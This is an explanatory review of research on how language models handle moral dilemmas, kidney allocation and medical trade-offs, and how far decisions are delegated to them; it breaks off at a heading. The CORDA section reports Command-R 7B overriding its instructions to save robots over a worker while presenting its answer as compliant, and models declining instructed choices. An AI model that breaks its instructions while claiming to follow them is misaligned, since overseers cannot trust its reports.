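A hospital will struggle to defend an AI's recommendation to the patient it disadvantages if rewording the question would have reversed the recommendation. Researchers have tested language models for this kind of consistency mostly with sacrificial dilemmas. Companies replace their models every few months, so several of the best-known results describe models that newer ones have already surpassed.

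### A bias towards "no"

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate runs into serious trouble. They could ask a chatbot whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on the call instead of helping, and the model answers "no" to both. The first "no" means staying on the call and the second means leaving it, so the advice depends only on how the user words the question.

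*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), an article covering the journal paper, describes its four studies. In the first, the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample.

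The models favoured inaction more than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or only carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required only carrying on, as when someone keeps a job they hate because it helps others.

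The bias towards "no" is a separate problem. The researchers found it again in a second study, which used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, which used everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum. In the Reddit cases, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7. If a health authority asks such a model whether to close the valley clinic, both biases favour keeping it open, but they conflict if the authority asks whether to keep it open.

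The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the two biases. One was trained only to predict text, one was trained further (fine-tuned) to be a chatbot, and one was trained on the results of psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the biases strongly. This is good evidence that this fine-tuning produced them in Llama, though other companies train their models differently. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that older models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent.

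### The same bias in newer models

All four models in the study by Cheung and colleagues are now out of date. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) used 20 dilemmas from their materials to test ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Huang varied how much the models reasoned before answering and collected 1.35 million responses.

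A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, because it favours the word "no", or because "no" usually comes second in the instruction to answer "yes or no". Huang separated these causes by replacing "approve" with "oppose", reversing the order of "yes" and "no", and replacing them with neutral labels such as A and B. The neutral labels also show whether a model tends to affirm whatever the question proposes. The results below are from models answering without extended reasoning.

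| Model | Total yes/no gap | Due to the word | Due to the order | Pull towards affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A gap of −0.91 means Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse the sacrifice when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". Luna had the strongest tendency to affirm, even though it would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. But when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, that tendency fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

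The effect of the wording also depends on how close the dilemma is for the model. Huang first had each model rate how acceptable the two courses of action were. The difference between the ratings gives θ, which runs from −1 (firmly against the sacrifice) to +1 (firmly for it). If m is the pull of the wording and s describes how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other, the chance of endorsing the sacrifice is

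p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s) when "no" does,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Take m = −0.4 and s = 0.2. A model that is evenly balanced, with θ = 0, endorses the sacrifice 12 per cent of the time in one wording and 88 per cent in the other. With θ = 1, the figures are 95 and 99.9 per cent. The wording therefore matters most in close cases, and a model can look consistent just because somebody tested it on easy questions.

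More reasoning often reduced bias. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap 0.70 closer to zero, and Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest setting. Still, all 23 combinations of model and setting showed at least one statistically significant bias. Huang did not correct for testing so many effects, so some of the small ones may be due to chance, but chance could hardly explain the largest.

The most encouraging results came when models stated their decisions in their own words instead of answering yes or no. In this format, 97.5 per cent of the answers committed to one course of action. Two families of models, used as judges, agreed on how to classify 99.3 per cent of the answers both had scored. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' own acceptability ratings (median .87). Newer models therefore seem to have fairly steady leanings, which yes/no questions distort. An authority would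 do better to ask a model which clinic should close and why than to ask for a yes or a no.

### Pulling a lever and pushing a man

In *CORDA* (August 2026), Singh, Williams and colleagues examined these leanings by giving 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, including Gemma 4 26B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B. The dilemmas covered trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and conflicts between people. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and the researchers acknowledge that more capable models might behave differently.

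In each dilemma, sacrificing one person would save five. All ten models pulled the lever in more than 90 per cent of runs. In the footbridge case, nine of the ten chose not to push in more than half of runs, even when their instructions ranked minimising human harm first. The models almost never complied when the same instructions required throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for his organs.

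The researchers also inferred each model's order of values by scoring its uninstructed answers against four ordered lists of rules. For the footbridge dilemma, one list ranks avoiding direct physical harm to people above minimising the number of people harmed. A utilitarian list has only the second rule. The score is a weighted average of how often the model satisfies each rule, and each rule has more weight than all the rules below it combined.

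Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and a model pushes in one run out of ten. It satisfies the rule against direct harm 90 per cent of the time and the rule about numbers 10 per cent, so it scores (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/3 = 0.63 on the first list. It scores 0.1 on the utilitarian list. The researchers infer a model's order of values from the list that gives it the highest score. For nine of the ten models, that list had the rule against direct harm at the top. Llama 3.1 8B's answers fitted a utilitarian list best.

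This inference is weaker than it seems, because a model that does not rank values can still appear to put the rule against direct harm first. Suppose a model tosses a coin in the switch case, where neither option involves direct physical harm. It scores 0.5 on the utilitarian list but (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/3 = 0.83 on the other, because both options satisfy the rule against direct harm. *CORDA* warns that scores on different lists are not comparable. The contrast between the lever and the push is much better evidence, because it does not depend on the scoring.

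Singh and colleagues also sorted the cases by whether instructions could correct a wrong choice. Instructions failed to correct between 14 and 27 per cent of each model's cases, and the rate was highest for medical dilemmas, at 31 per cent. An aversion to harming people does not explain all of these failures. Command-R 7B, under instructions to protect humans before robots, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. Its stated justification was that the robots could rescue people in future.

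Many people will be glad that a model refuses to recommend killing a patient for his organs, whatever its instructions. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted a filter that would do the same. But an authority that has agreed on a welfare function needs to know when the model advising it is using a different rule. Officials can reconsider if the model declines openly, whereas Command-R's answer violates the instructions while presenting itself as following them.

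### Whether safety training explains the refusals

Singh and colleagues suggest that the refusals come from safety training, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly and so teach models to avoid anything resembling harm. On this account, a model that won't push has learned which sentences get low ratings, and this training is strong enough to override an explicit instruction.

The suggestion is plausible, but *CORDA* did not test it, because it did not compare models before and after such training. The Llama experiment by Cheung and colleagues did, and it supports the general idea that chatbot training makes models favour inaction. That cannot be the whole explanation here, though, because the same models readily pull levers.

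The models may instead have learned the contrast from human writing, since philosophers have published a great deal about it. A system that learned to predict this writing might give the usual pair of answers without any safety training. Researchers could check by testing one model on both cases before and after fine-tuning. If the model already refused to push before fine-tuning, safety training could not be the original cause.

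### Models that reason before answering

According to the dual-process theory, controlled reasoning leads people towards utilitarian answers. Some researchers have asked whether language models also give more utilitarian answers when they write out their reasoning first.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked each of two OpenAI models from 2024 about each case 1,000 times. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never advised pushing the man. The reasoning model o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2 per cent of the time and pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time. The two models may differ in other ways besides reasoning, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the difference.

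A closer comparison gave a much smaller effect. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and paired reasoning and ordinary versions where possible. The models gave 3,780 answers to 27 puzzles from an online collection of absurd trolley problems, each framed in ten ways, for example by telling the model to reason as a utilitarian or to put family first. Reasoning raised the share of interventions by seven percentage points in both Qwen and Gemini. In Qwen, it did not bring the answers closer to the public's votes.

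The moral framing affected the models' answers more than their reasoning did. The models intervened 66 per cent of the time with no stated philosophy, 82 per cent under utilitarianism and 31 per cent under loyalty to family. Their explanations contradicted their answers 14 per cent of the time under deontology and 5 per cent under utilitarianism.

These figures need caution because willingness to intervene is not the same as utilitarianism. In one puzzle, as the paper prints it, the trolley will roll for eternity and harms nobody. The paper also gives public support for sacrificing oneself as 38 per cent in one place and 82 per cent in another. Since every puzzle involves a lever, the study cannot show whether reasoning makes a model more willing to push a person.

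*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), a newer and better-designed comparison, tests the same five models with reasoning on and off across 100 scenarios. The majority verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Reasoning seems to change the justification more readily than the verdict, since the ethical theory that a model gave as its basis changed in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

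Claude's answers may have been stable partly because it reasoned so little. It used an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while Qwen used 2,639. Most of the scenarios were also easy, in that all five models agreed on 79 of them without reasoning. On the other 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 out of ten without reasoning to 6.7 with it. This suggests some convergence, but the increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

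Madur also found that the models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. This is compatible with Huang's results because Madur's paraphrases did not reverse the question, and the prompt asked for a verdict in words and a few sentences of reasons as well as a binary judgement. A model can be consistent across such paraphrases and still answer "no" to both of two opposite questions.

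### Models that discuss the case with each other

An authority might hope for steadier advice if several copies of a model discussed the case, as a committee would. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, using GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ and two Qwen models, all now fairly old. Each model rated the acceptability of harmful acts from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree, and then each copy gave a private rating.

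Groups accepted harm more than single models did. Across all the dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 (an effect of 0.31 on a logarithmic scale). In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone, it multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (an effect of 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas. The effect varied between models, from about 1.8 times the odds for GPT-4.1, where only groups of three showed a significant shift, to 5.2 times for Gemma 3. Since closing a clinic is an impersonal harm, the shift may matter less for a health authority than the overall result suggests.

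Human groups shift in the same direction. To compare the reasons for the shift, Keshmirian and colleagues used a set of questions that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and a preference for inaction. Earlier research with these questions found that human groups become more sensitive to consequences but no less sensitive to rules. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models differ from people, because in groups some models became more impartial and others became more willing to break rules. GPT-4.1, for instance, became more accepting of breaking a rule when doing so had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some choices with the worst consequences.

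The evidence for this contrast is mixed. When the researchers combined all the models, the only significant increase was for actions that had the best consequences and broke no rule, a result they describe as similar to the human pattern. Their impartiality results are also hard to interpret. They write that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence, the willingness to count everyone equally. But the table, if its labels are correct, shows lower scores for five of the six models and greater acceptance of instrumental harm for five. If the signs are reversed, the groups became more impartial but less willing to accept instrumental harm, which fits poorly with the main finding.

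It is also unclear whether being in a group caused the shift. The groups argued for six rounds before their final rating, so longer deliberation might have had the same effect on a single model. A fairer comparison would give one model six rounds to question its own answer.

### What a trolley test can show

Pfeffer's team began its prompts with "You know the Trolley Problem" or "You know the Footbridge Dilemma" and went straight to the question, without describing the dilemma. A model could answer by repeating what people usually say about these cases, even if it couldn't reason through an unfamiliar one. Even studies that describe the dilemmas in full mostly use famous ones, and Huang and Singh's group both acknowledge that these may have been in the models' training data.

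Changing a detail so that the famous answer becomes wrong can show whether a model is relying on recall. If the five people on the track are already dead, diverting the trolley would kill somebody for nothing, so a model that still pulls the lever is probably repeating a memorised answer. Changes that should make no difference are also useful tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld.

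A refusal to push is even harder to interpret. People may refuse partly because they are averse to the act itself, but a model's refusal can look the same and have a quite different cause. When given the footbridge dilemma, o1-mini declined to answer in 33.1 per cent of requests, which Pfeffer and colleagues attribute mainly to restrictions on violent content. Such a restriction could block an answer without the model comparing one life with five.

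The dilemmas in *CORDA* also differ in more than physical contact. The models' answers would fit either the doctrine of double effect or an aversion to direct harm, because pushing the man and killing the patient both use a person as a means. The looping-track case could help to separate the two explanations, because pulling the lever there also uses a person as a means. A model that pulls that lever but refuses to push the man is responding to something other than the use of a person as a means.

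Most of these tests also force a choice. Ding and colleagues told their models to answer "without evasion", and *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* repeated the request when a model declined to choose. This makes the answers easy to count, but it rules out responses that an authority might value, such as asking how sick the valley's patients are or proposing to open the clinic two days a week. *CORDA* counts a refusal as a decision to let the default outcome happen, which is reasonable when a trolley is seconds away but not when a board could decide at next month's meeting.

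An authority can learn little about how a model would handle budget decisions from its willingness to pull the lever in a trolley problem. The trolley problem is a choice between five certain deaths and one, whereas a choice between clinics involves uncertain harms of different kinds, and the totals may be close. An authority would learn more from tests in which models divide scarce organs or treatment between patients.

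## How language models share out scarce organs and care, and how sure they are

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented in June 2026, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine language models a choice much closer to a hospital's than any trolley problem. Two patients need a kidney, but only one kidney is available. The model reads a short description of each patient and chooses who gets it. The researchers compared the models' choices with those people had made in three earlier studies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which their makers have since replaced.

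Tests like this can help to show whether a model's weights are defensible and whether its confidence matches the difficulty of the choice.

### The weights behind the choices

In the first experiment, the patients differed in age (18, 32, 55 or 90), in how much they drank each day before their diagnosis (nothing, one drink or two) and in how many family members depended on them (none, one or two). Nine of the 14 pairs of patients differed in only one of these respects, and the other five required a trade-off. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

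Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also preferred the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models agreed with most people when the patients differed only in number of dependants, but not when they also differed in age or drinking habits.

The second experiment tested how the models combined several facts. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission, which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers put these pairs to 30 separate runs of each model and compared the results with the answers of 289 people. The models agreed with people about the best two kinds of patient and the worst two. For the other four, people generally gave age the most weight, while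 many of the models gave more weight to drinking.

Several models seemed to decide by a single fact. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, so they would give a kidney to a 30-year-old with a history of cancer who has five drinks a day rather than to a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks. People also tended to favour the young, but sometimes chose the older patient in a case like that.

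Dickerson and colleagues compare this behaviour to a lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same, and drinking would matter only if the patients were the same age. A hospital could hardly defend such a rule, because a heavy drinker who was one day younger than the other patient would get the kidney.

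However, the same choices could come from a rule that gives age a large but limited weight. Suppose a patient gets 3 points for being young, 2 for drinking rarely and 2 for being healthy. Youth outweighs either of the other advantages but not both together, as sometimes happened among people. If youth is worth 5 points instead, the younger patient is chosen every time. But this rule would presumably give far fewer points for being 49 instead of 50, so drinking could decide between two patients that close in age. Researchers would have to narrow the age gap in steps and see whether a model's choice changes to find out which rule it follows.

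A third set of questions included cases that had divided people in earlier research. When one patient was better in every respect, over 90 per cent of people usually agreed on whom to choose, and the models made the same choice. In the controversial cases, most models often chose differently from the majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list and to obesity. An authority could defend counting years gained, as the designers of the UK's liver score did. Counting hours of work would be much harder to defend, because it puts retired people and many disabled people at a disadvantage.

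### When the models could toss a coin

Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, 17.3 per cent of people's choices went to the less popular patient. For the models, the figure was between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent. The researchers consider this a fault, because always giving the same answer hides the disagreement among reasonable people.

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one model answering many times against many people. One person who answered the same question 60 times would probably repeat herself too. A hospital also wants consistent advice. If a model copied the spread of human opinion, it would recommend giving about one kidney in six to the patient whom most people would pass over, and no one could explain why to the other patient. It would do better to give the same recommendation each time and add that a sixth of people would disagree. Dickerson and colleagues similarly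 suggest showing users several plausible recommendations and how common each one is.

The next experiment tested indecision more directly by adding a third option, to flip a coin. People chose it fairly evenly across the pairs, but the models seldom chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. The result for "I need more information" is more worrying, because the models knew only three facts about each patient and a real doctor would want to know more.

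The researchers then tried to train four open models to be indecisive. They used the choices of 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs. The models learned from each person's first 30 choices and then predicted the last ten. Qwen-3-14B improved the most, with its accuracy rising from 58 to 77 per cent when a coin toss was not an option and from 45 to 66 per cent when it was. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of questions, scored 78 per cent without the coin toss and 64 per cent with it, so a language model seems to have no special advantage at this task.

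Before training, none of the four models ever tossed the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed the coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

That may be too harsh. The questions described the two patients but not the person answering, so the models had no information about whose choice they were predicting. Suppose 30 per cent of people would toss a coin over a certain pair. A model that tossed a coin 30 per cent of the time would match the group's rate exactly. Yet in 70 per cent of the cases where it tossed a coin, the person would have chosen a patient, and it would miss 70 per cent of people's coin tosses. A fairer score would compare how often people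 and the model toss a coin over each pair.

### Patients who damaged their own health

Three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, have since found models that leave the decision to chance most of the time. Their paper *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026) reports tests of 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 versions.

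Two patients again need one kidney. Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which can cause kidney failure, and patient A never did. The doctor expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant. The model can choose A, choose B or decide randomly.

In an earlier study using these questions, people chose A 67.6 per cent of the time and B only 3.2 per cent. The models decided randomly in 82.6 per cent of trials, though not because they thought B blameless. In a related set of cases, people and models rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour almost identically (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5), but the models thought it more unfair to decide on that basis (5.6 out of 7, against people's 3.9).

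Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgement and consequence, though they accept that the models' answers are consistent with each other. Someone can believe that a smoker is responsible for smoking and also that hospitals should not punish him for it. The models mostly give this argument in their written reasoning. In a follow-up with five versions, 279 answers rated B highly responsible and still left the decision to chance. In 97 per cent of these, the model acknowledged B's responsibility but gave fairness as its reason for setting it aside. However, the researchers classified the answers with a fairly crude keyword search, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

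What B could have known also affected the models' ratings more than people's. When B had no easy way of learning the risk, the models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08 out of 7, while people's ratings hardly moved. The models' ratings were about as low when a person or an AI system had told B the habit was safe. On this point, the models' ratings seem easier to defend than people's, because it is odd to blame someone as much for a risk he could not have known about as for one he knowingly took.

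The models also preferred chance in cases about lung cancer and hip replacement, and extended reasoning made this preference slightly stronger. But when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices dropped from 83 to 64 per cent, so the earlier questions and cases had made the models more likely to choose at random. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, while GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of trials. Because of such differences, a hospital that switched models could unintentionally reverse its policy on smokers.

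The older models rarely chose to toss a coin, while the newer ones often did. Hosseini and colleagues think the difference lies in the cases. The patients in the first study differed in age, health or dependants, which many people accept as grounds for choosing. In the second they differed only in past behaviour, and the doctor had ruled out any effect on their prospects. The older models had no such assurance about drinking, which could also explain why they favoured lighter drinkers even when nothing else differed. But the models had changed too, and only Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies. Giving the original pairs to the newer models would help separate the two explanations.

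A model that leaves the decision to chance is also not necessarily in doubt, so the number of random choices can't show how sure it is. In the follow-up, GPT-5.5 decided randomly in all 90 of its trials, which looks more like a firm policy. If past behaviour should not count and both patients would benefit equally, they are tied, and a model can be fully confident that a random choice is right. But a model might also choose randomly because it lacks information, or because it regards the patients as on a par.

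### Equal shares and rare diseases

The other study from August 2026, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI advisers are less utilitarian than people tend to expect. The older models fit that expectation better, since they gave weight to years gained. The study gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. In one case, a 35-year-old woman with worsening leg stiffness asks for an experimental gene therapy. It has a small chance of helping her move better, but it has caused lasting harm to nearly as many patients as it has helped. The model must decide whether to go ahead, and can answer only "A" or "B".

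The researchers had given each option a hidden label naming one of the four standard principles of medical ethics, such as autonomy or justice. They then calculated how often each model chose the option labelled with a given principle when one was available. Justice had the highest rate for every model, from 57 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. A model choosing at random would score about 50 per cent, so the preference is clear but not overwhelming.

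Zhao and colleagues divided justice into helping those in greatest need, removing barriers to care, sharing resources equally, and producing the most benefit overall. When the models chose justice, they chose equal sharing more often than any other kind. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models put equal distribution ahead of benefit to the patient, and give too little weight to how ill people are. If so, a health authority that had adopted a utilitarian or prioritarian rule would be getting advice based on a different rule.

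But the study's definition of equality makes this less certain. It includes whether a therapy costing, say, two million dollars a year is justified when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Someone who wants equal shares would refuse to pay for it, but so would a utilitarian who thought the money would save more lives elsewhere. The models' choices are good evidence that they do not simply do whatever most helps the patient in front of them, but weaker evidence that they would give up a larger total benefit for the sake of equality. To test that, researchers would need cases in which the equal division clearly does less good.

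The researchers also report that the answers depended heavily on who was deciding. For three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the decision-maker was an individual as when it was a committee. A patient and a health authority's board, which is a committee, might therefore get different advice about the same case.

However, the researchers compared different cases rather than the same case with different decision-makers. Nearly all the cases involving justice had a committee in charge (324 of the 357 responses from the GPT models). The models may have favoured autonomy less often in committee cases because it conflicted with justice there. Researchers could test this by changing "committee" to "doctor" in each case and leaving everything else the same.

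The study has other limits. GPT-4.1 wrote the first drafts of the cases and was also one of the models tested, although reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked the final set. No humans answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether doctors or patients would have chosen justice less often than the models did.

### Difficulty in words and in choices

In *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper from December 2025, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu asked models how hard they found the choices, which none of the studies above did. They adapted a psychology experiment on people that distinguishes three kinds of trade-off by whether the options involve "sacred" values, which people think nobody should give up for money or convenience.

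- In a *taboo* trade-off, a sacred value competes with an ordinary one, as when a company has to choose between its workers' safety and higher profits.
- In a *routine* trade-off, both values are ordinary. An example is choosing between a job with better pay and one with a shorter commute.
- In a *tragic* trade-off, both values are sacred. The head of a company might have enough money to make a factory safer or to stop it polluting, but not both.

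People find tragic trade-offs the hardest. They find taboo ones the easiest, because they can just choose the sacred value. In April 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek V3 one trade-off of each kind, 15 times per model, for 60 trials in total. The models marked their choice on a sliding scale between the two options, then rated how difficult the choice was.

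| Trade-off | Mean difficulty | Mean position on the scale | Chose option 1 | Chose the midpoint | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 1.48 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 3.45 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 2.65 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

Like people, the models rated taboo trade-offs as easier, but on average they rated tragic ones no harder than routine ones. Only 40 per cent of the trials showed the human order of difficulty, and the models differed widely. GPT-4o produced that order in 13 of its 15 trials and Claude in one.

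People facing tragic trade-offs split about evenly between the options, perhaps because the options are on a par. The models rated these decisions as difficult, yet took the same side in 52 of 60 trials. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to shedding crocodile tears, and say that in a person it would be a sign of duplicity. In the Ash Center's *Q & A* about the paper, Hubbard suggests that the models have a hidden hierarchy of values.

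The charge of duplicity is too strong, because a choice can be painful and still have a clear answer, as with the last intensive-care bed. The models' preferences were also weaker than the count suggests. On a scale where lower numbers mean a stronger preference for option 1, they averaged 2.65 for tragic trade-offs and 1.48 for taboo ones. They favoured option 1 in both, but less strongly in the harder, tragic choices, as a well-calibrated adviser should.

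The evidence for a hidden hierarchy is better but still limited. The study used only two tragic trade-offs, and in both the favoured option dealt with an immediate danger (unsafe work or flooding) and was also option 1. In the routine trade-offs, which involved no sacred values, option 1 was also chosen in 26 of the 29 trials that produced a choice. Some of the agreement might therefore come from a tendency to pick the first option, and reversing the order would show how much.

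If the hierarchy is real, it matters regardless of whether the models are sincere about the difficulty. A manager who asked one of them about the factory would have received much the same advice as everyone else who asked, based on an unstated ranking of safety over pollution. Hubbard argues in the Ash Center interview that models should explain how much weight they give each value and recognise when a question is too morally complex for them to advise on. Explaining the weights would help an authority more, because one that has to close a clinic must still do so if the model declines to advise.

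### Whether people's choices are the right standard

The two kidney studies and *Crocodile Tears* all judge the models partly by comparing them with ordinary people. This has some merit because a public body needs people to accept its decisions. If its adviser's weights are very different from the public's, the body should at least know about the difference and be able to explain it.

But a model that disagrees with the public isn't necessarily wrong. Most people in the second kidney study would let a former smoker die to save someone whose prospects were no better, almost regardless of whether he could have known the risk. Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the disagreement, not endorsing either side. Participants in these studies were also mostly from Western countries, and they answered quickly about strangers in a questionnaire, which is not how a hospital would normally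 set its policy.

People's indecision is an even more doubtful standard than their choices. Someone may toss a coin because the patients' claims are evenly balanced, or because she doesn't want to decide who dies. Dickerson and colleagues mention this reluctance as a possible cause of indecision. The answers give some reason to suspect it, because people tossed coins at fairly similar rates across the pairs. If they had been responding to difficulty, they should have tossed coins much more often in the close cases.

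Avoiding responsibility in this way can lead to more deaths. In the example of the last intensive-care bed, the woman stood to gain more from the bed than the man did. Among the 200 patients in a hundred such pairs, about 110 will survive if the doctor always gives the bed to the one who stands to gain more, and about 95 will survive if the doctor tosses a coin. A model trained to copy people's coin tosses might learn to choose at random too, which would lose those 15 lives but improve its score on a test of how well it matches human indecision.

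### What a better test would measure

A better test would directly measure how much weight a model gives each factor. Researchers could start with two patients, one who would gain three more years of life from the kidney and one who had waited three years longer, and change one number at a time until the model changed its choice. This would show how many years of waiting the model treats as equal to one year of life. They could also ask the model to state that figure beforehand and check whether its choices match. A hospital could then publish the figure and debate it with patients, which it can't do with a win rate for "justice".

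To test a model's confidence, researchers need to identify hard cases without relying on how people answered them. One way is to ask a panel of patients, doctors and members of the public to agree on a range of defensible weights before the model sees any cases. Suppose the panel decides that a year of waiting should count for between half a year and a year and a half of extra life. If one patient has waited three years longer than another, the extra wait counts for between 1.5 and 4.5 years of extra life. If the other patient would gain three more years from the kidney, the choice depends on the weight used, and the model's answer should reflect that uncertainty. If that patient would gain six more years, every weight in the range favours giving them the kidney, and the model should be confident. A model would fail this test if it was 95 per cent sure in both cases or chose at random in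 both.

The test should also separate the reasons for not choosing. Dickerson and colleagues tried several wordings, but offered them one at a time. Researchers could instead let a model choose among four answers: the patients are tied, more facts are needed, defensible weights favour different patients, or chance is the fairest way to decide. They could check a claim of an exact tie by giving one patient an extra month of expected life, which should break it. If the model still chose a coin toss, the reason would be something other than a tie, such as a month being too little to decide who lives, and the hospital would want to know that reason.

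Finally, a good test would let the model ask questions. In all four studies, the models had to answer from a few lines of description and could not get more information. A doctor given only two kidney patients' ages, drinking habits and family sizes would ask how long each could survive on dialysis before judging who deserved the kidney.

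## Relying on the advice: trust, deference and who decides

A hospital could test a model's weights and confidence thoroughly and still use it badly, because its doctors might ignore good advice or accept bad advice without thinking. People often say that an AI system only advises and a person still decides. Whether that is true depends on how much of the choice the system has made before anyone sees its output, and on how people respond to it.

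### Degrees of delegation

The health authority could hand over a small part of the clinic decision, or all of it.

| Degree | What the system does | What remains for the officials |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimates the missed treatments and long waits that each closure would cause | Weighing the losses and choosing |
| Ranking under given weights | Applies the officials' weights to the forecasts and puts the closures in order | Setting the weights and choosing |
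| Recommendation | Names the clinic to close, using weights of its own | Accepting or rejecting the advice |
| Default | Schedules a closure that goes ahead unless somebody objects | Objecting in time |
| Decision | Closes a clinic | Switching the system off, or living with the result |

A system in any of the first three rows is an adviser. A default is a borderline case because busy officials may never look at it, which would leave the decision to the system.

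The order of the table's rows can mislead. The UK's liver score belongs near the bottom because it determines who gets the first offer of many livers without anyone weighing up the patients again. But committees approved its weights and can change them. A board that asks a chatbot which clinic to close and then votes has kept the final decision, but its members may not know what weights the chatbot used. In that respect, the board has delegated more than the transplant service.

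A system can also check a decision people have already made. The authority could ask it whether a draft closure plan breaks any promise to the valley. People seem more comfortable with this role than with AI making the decision. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people considered a system that checks moral compliance and 149 considered one that makes moral decisions. The average preference for using AI was 46.9 in the first group and 34.5 in the second, though individual answers varied a lot. When explaining their ethical judgements, 35 per cent of the first group mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of the second.

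### Trust in human and artificial advisers

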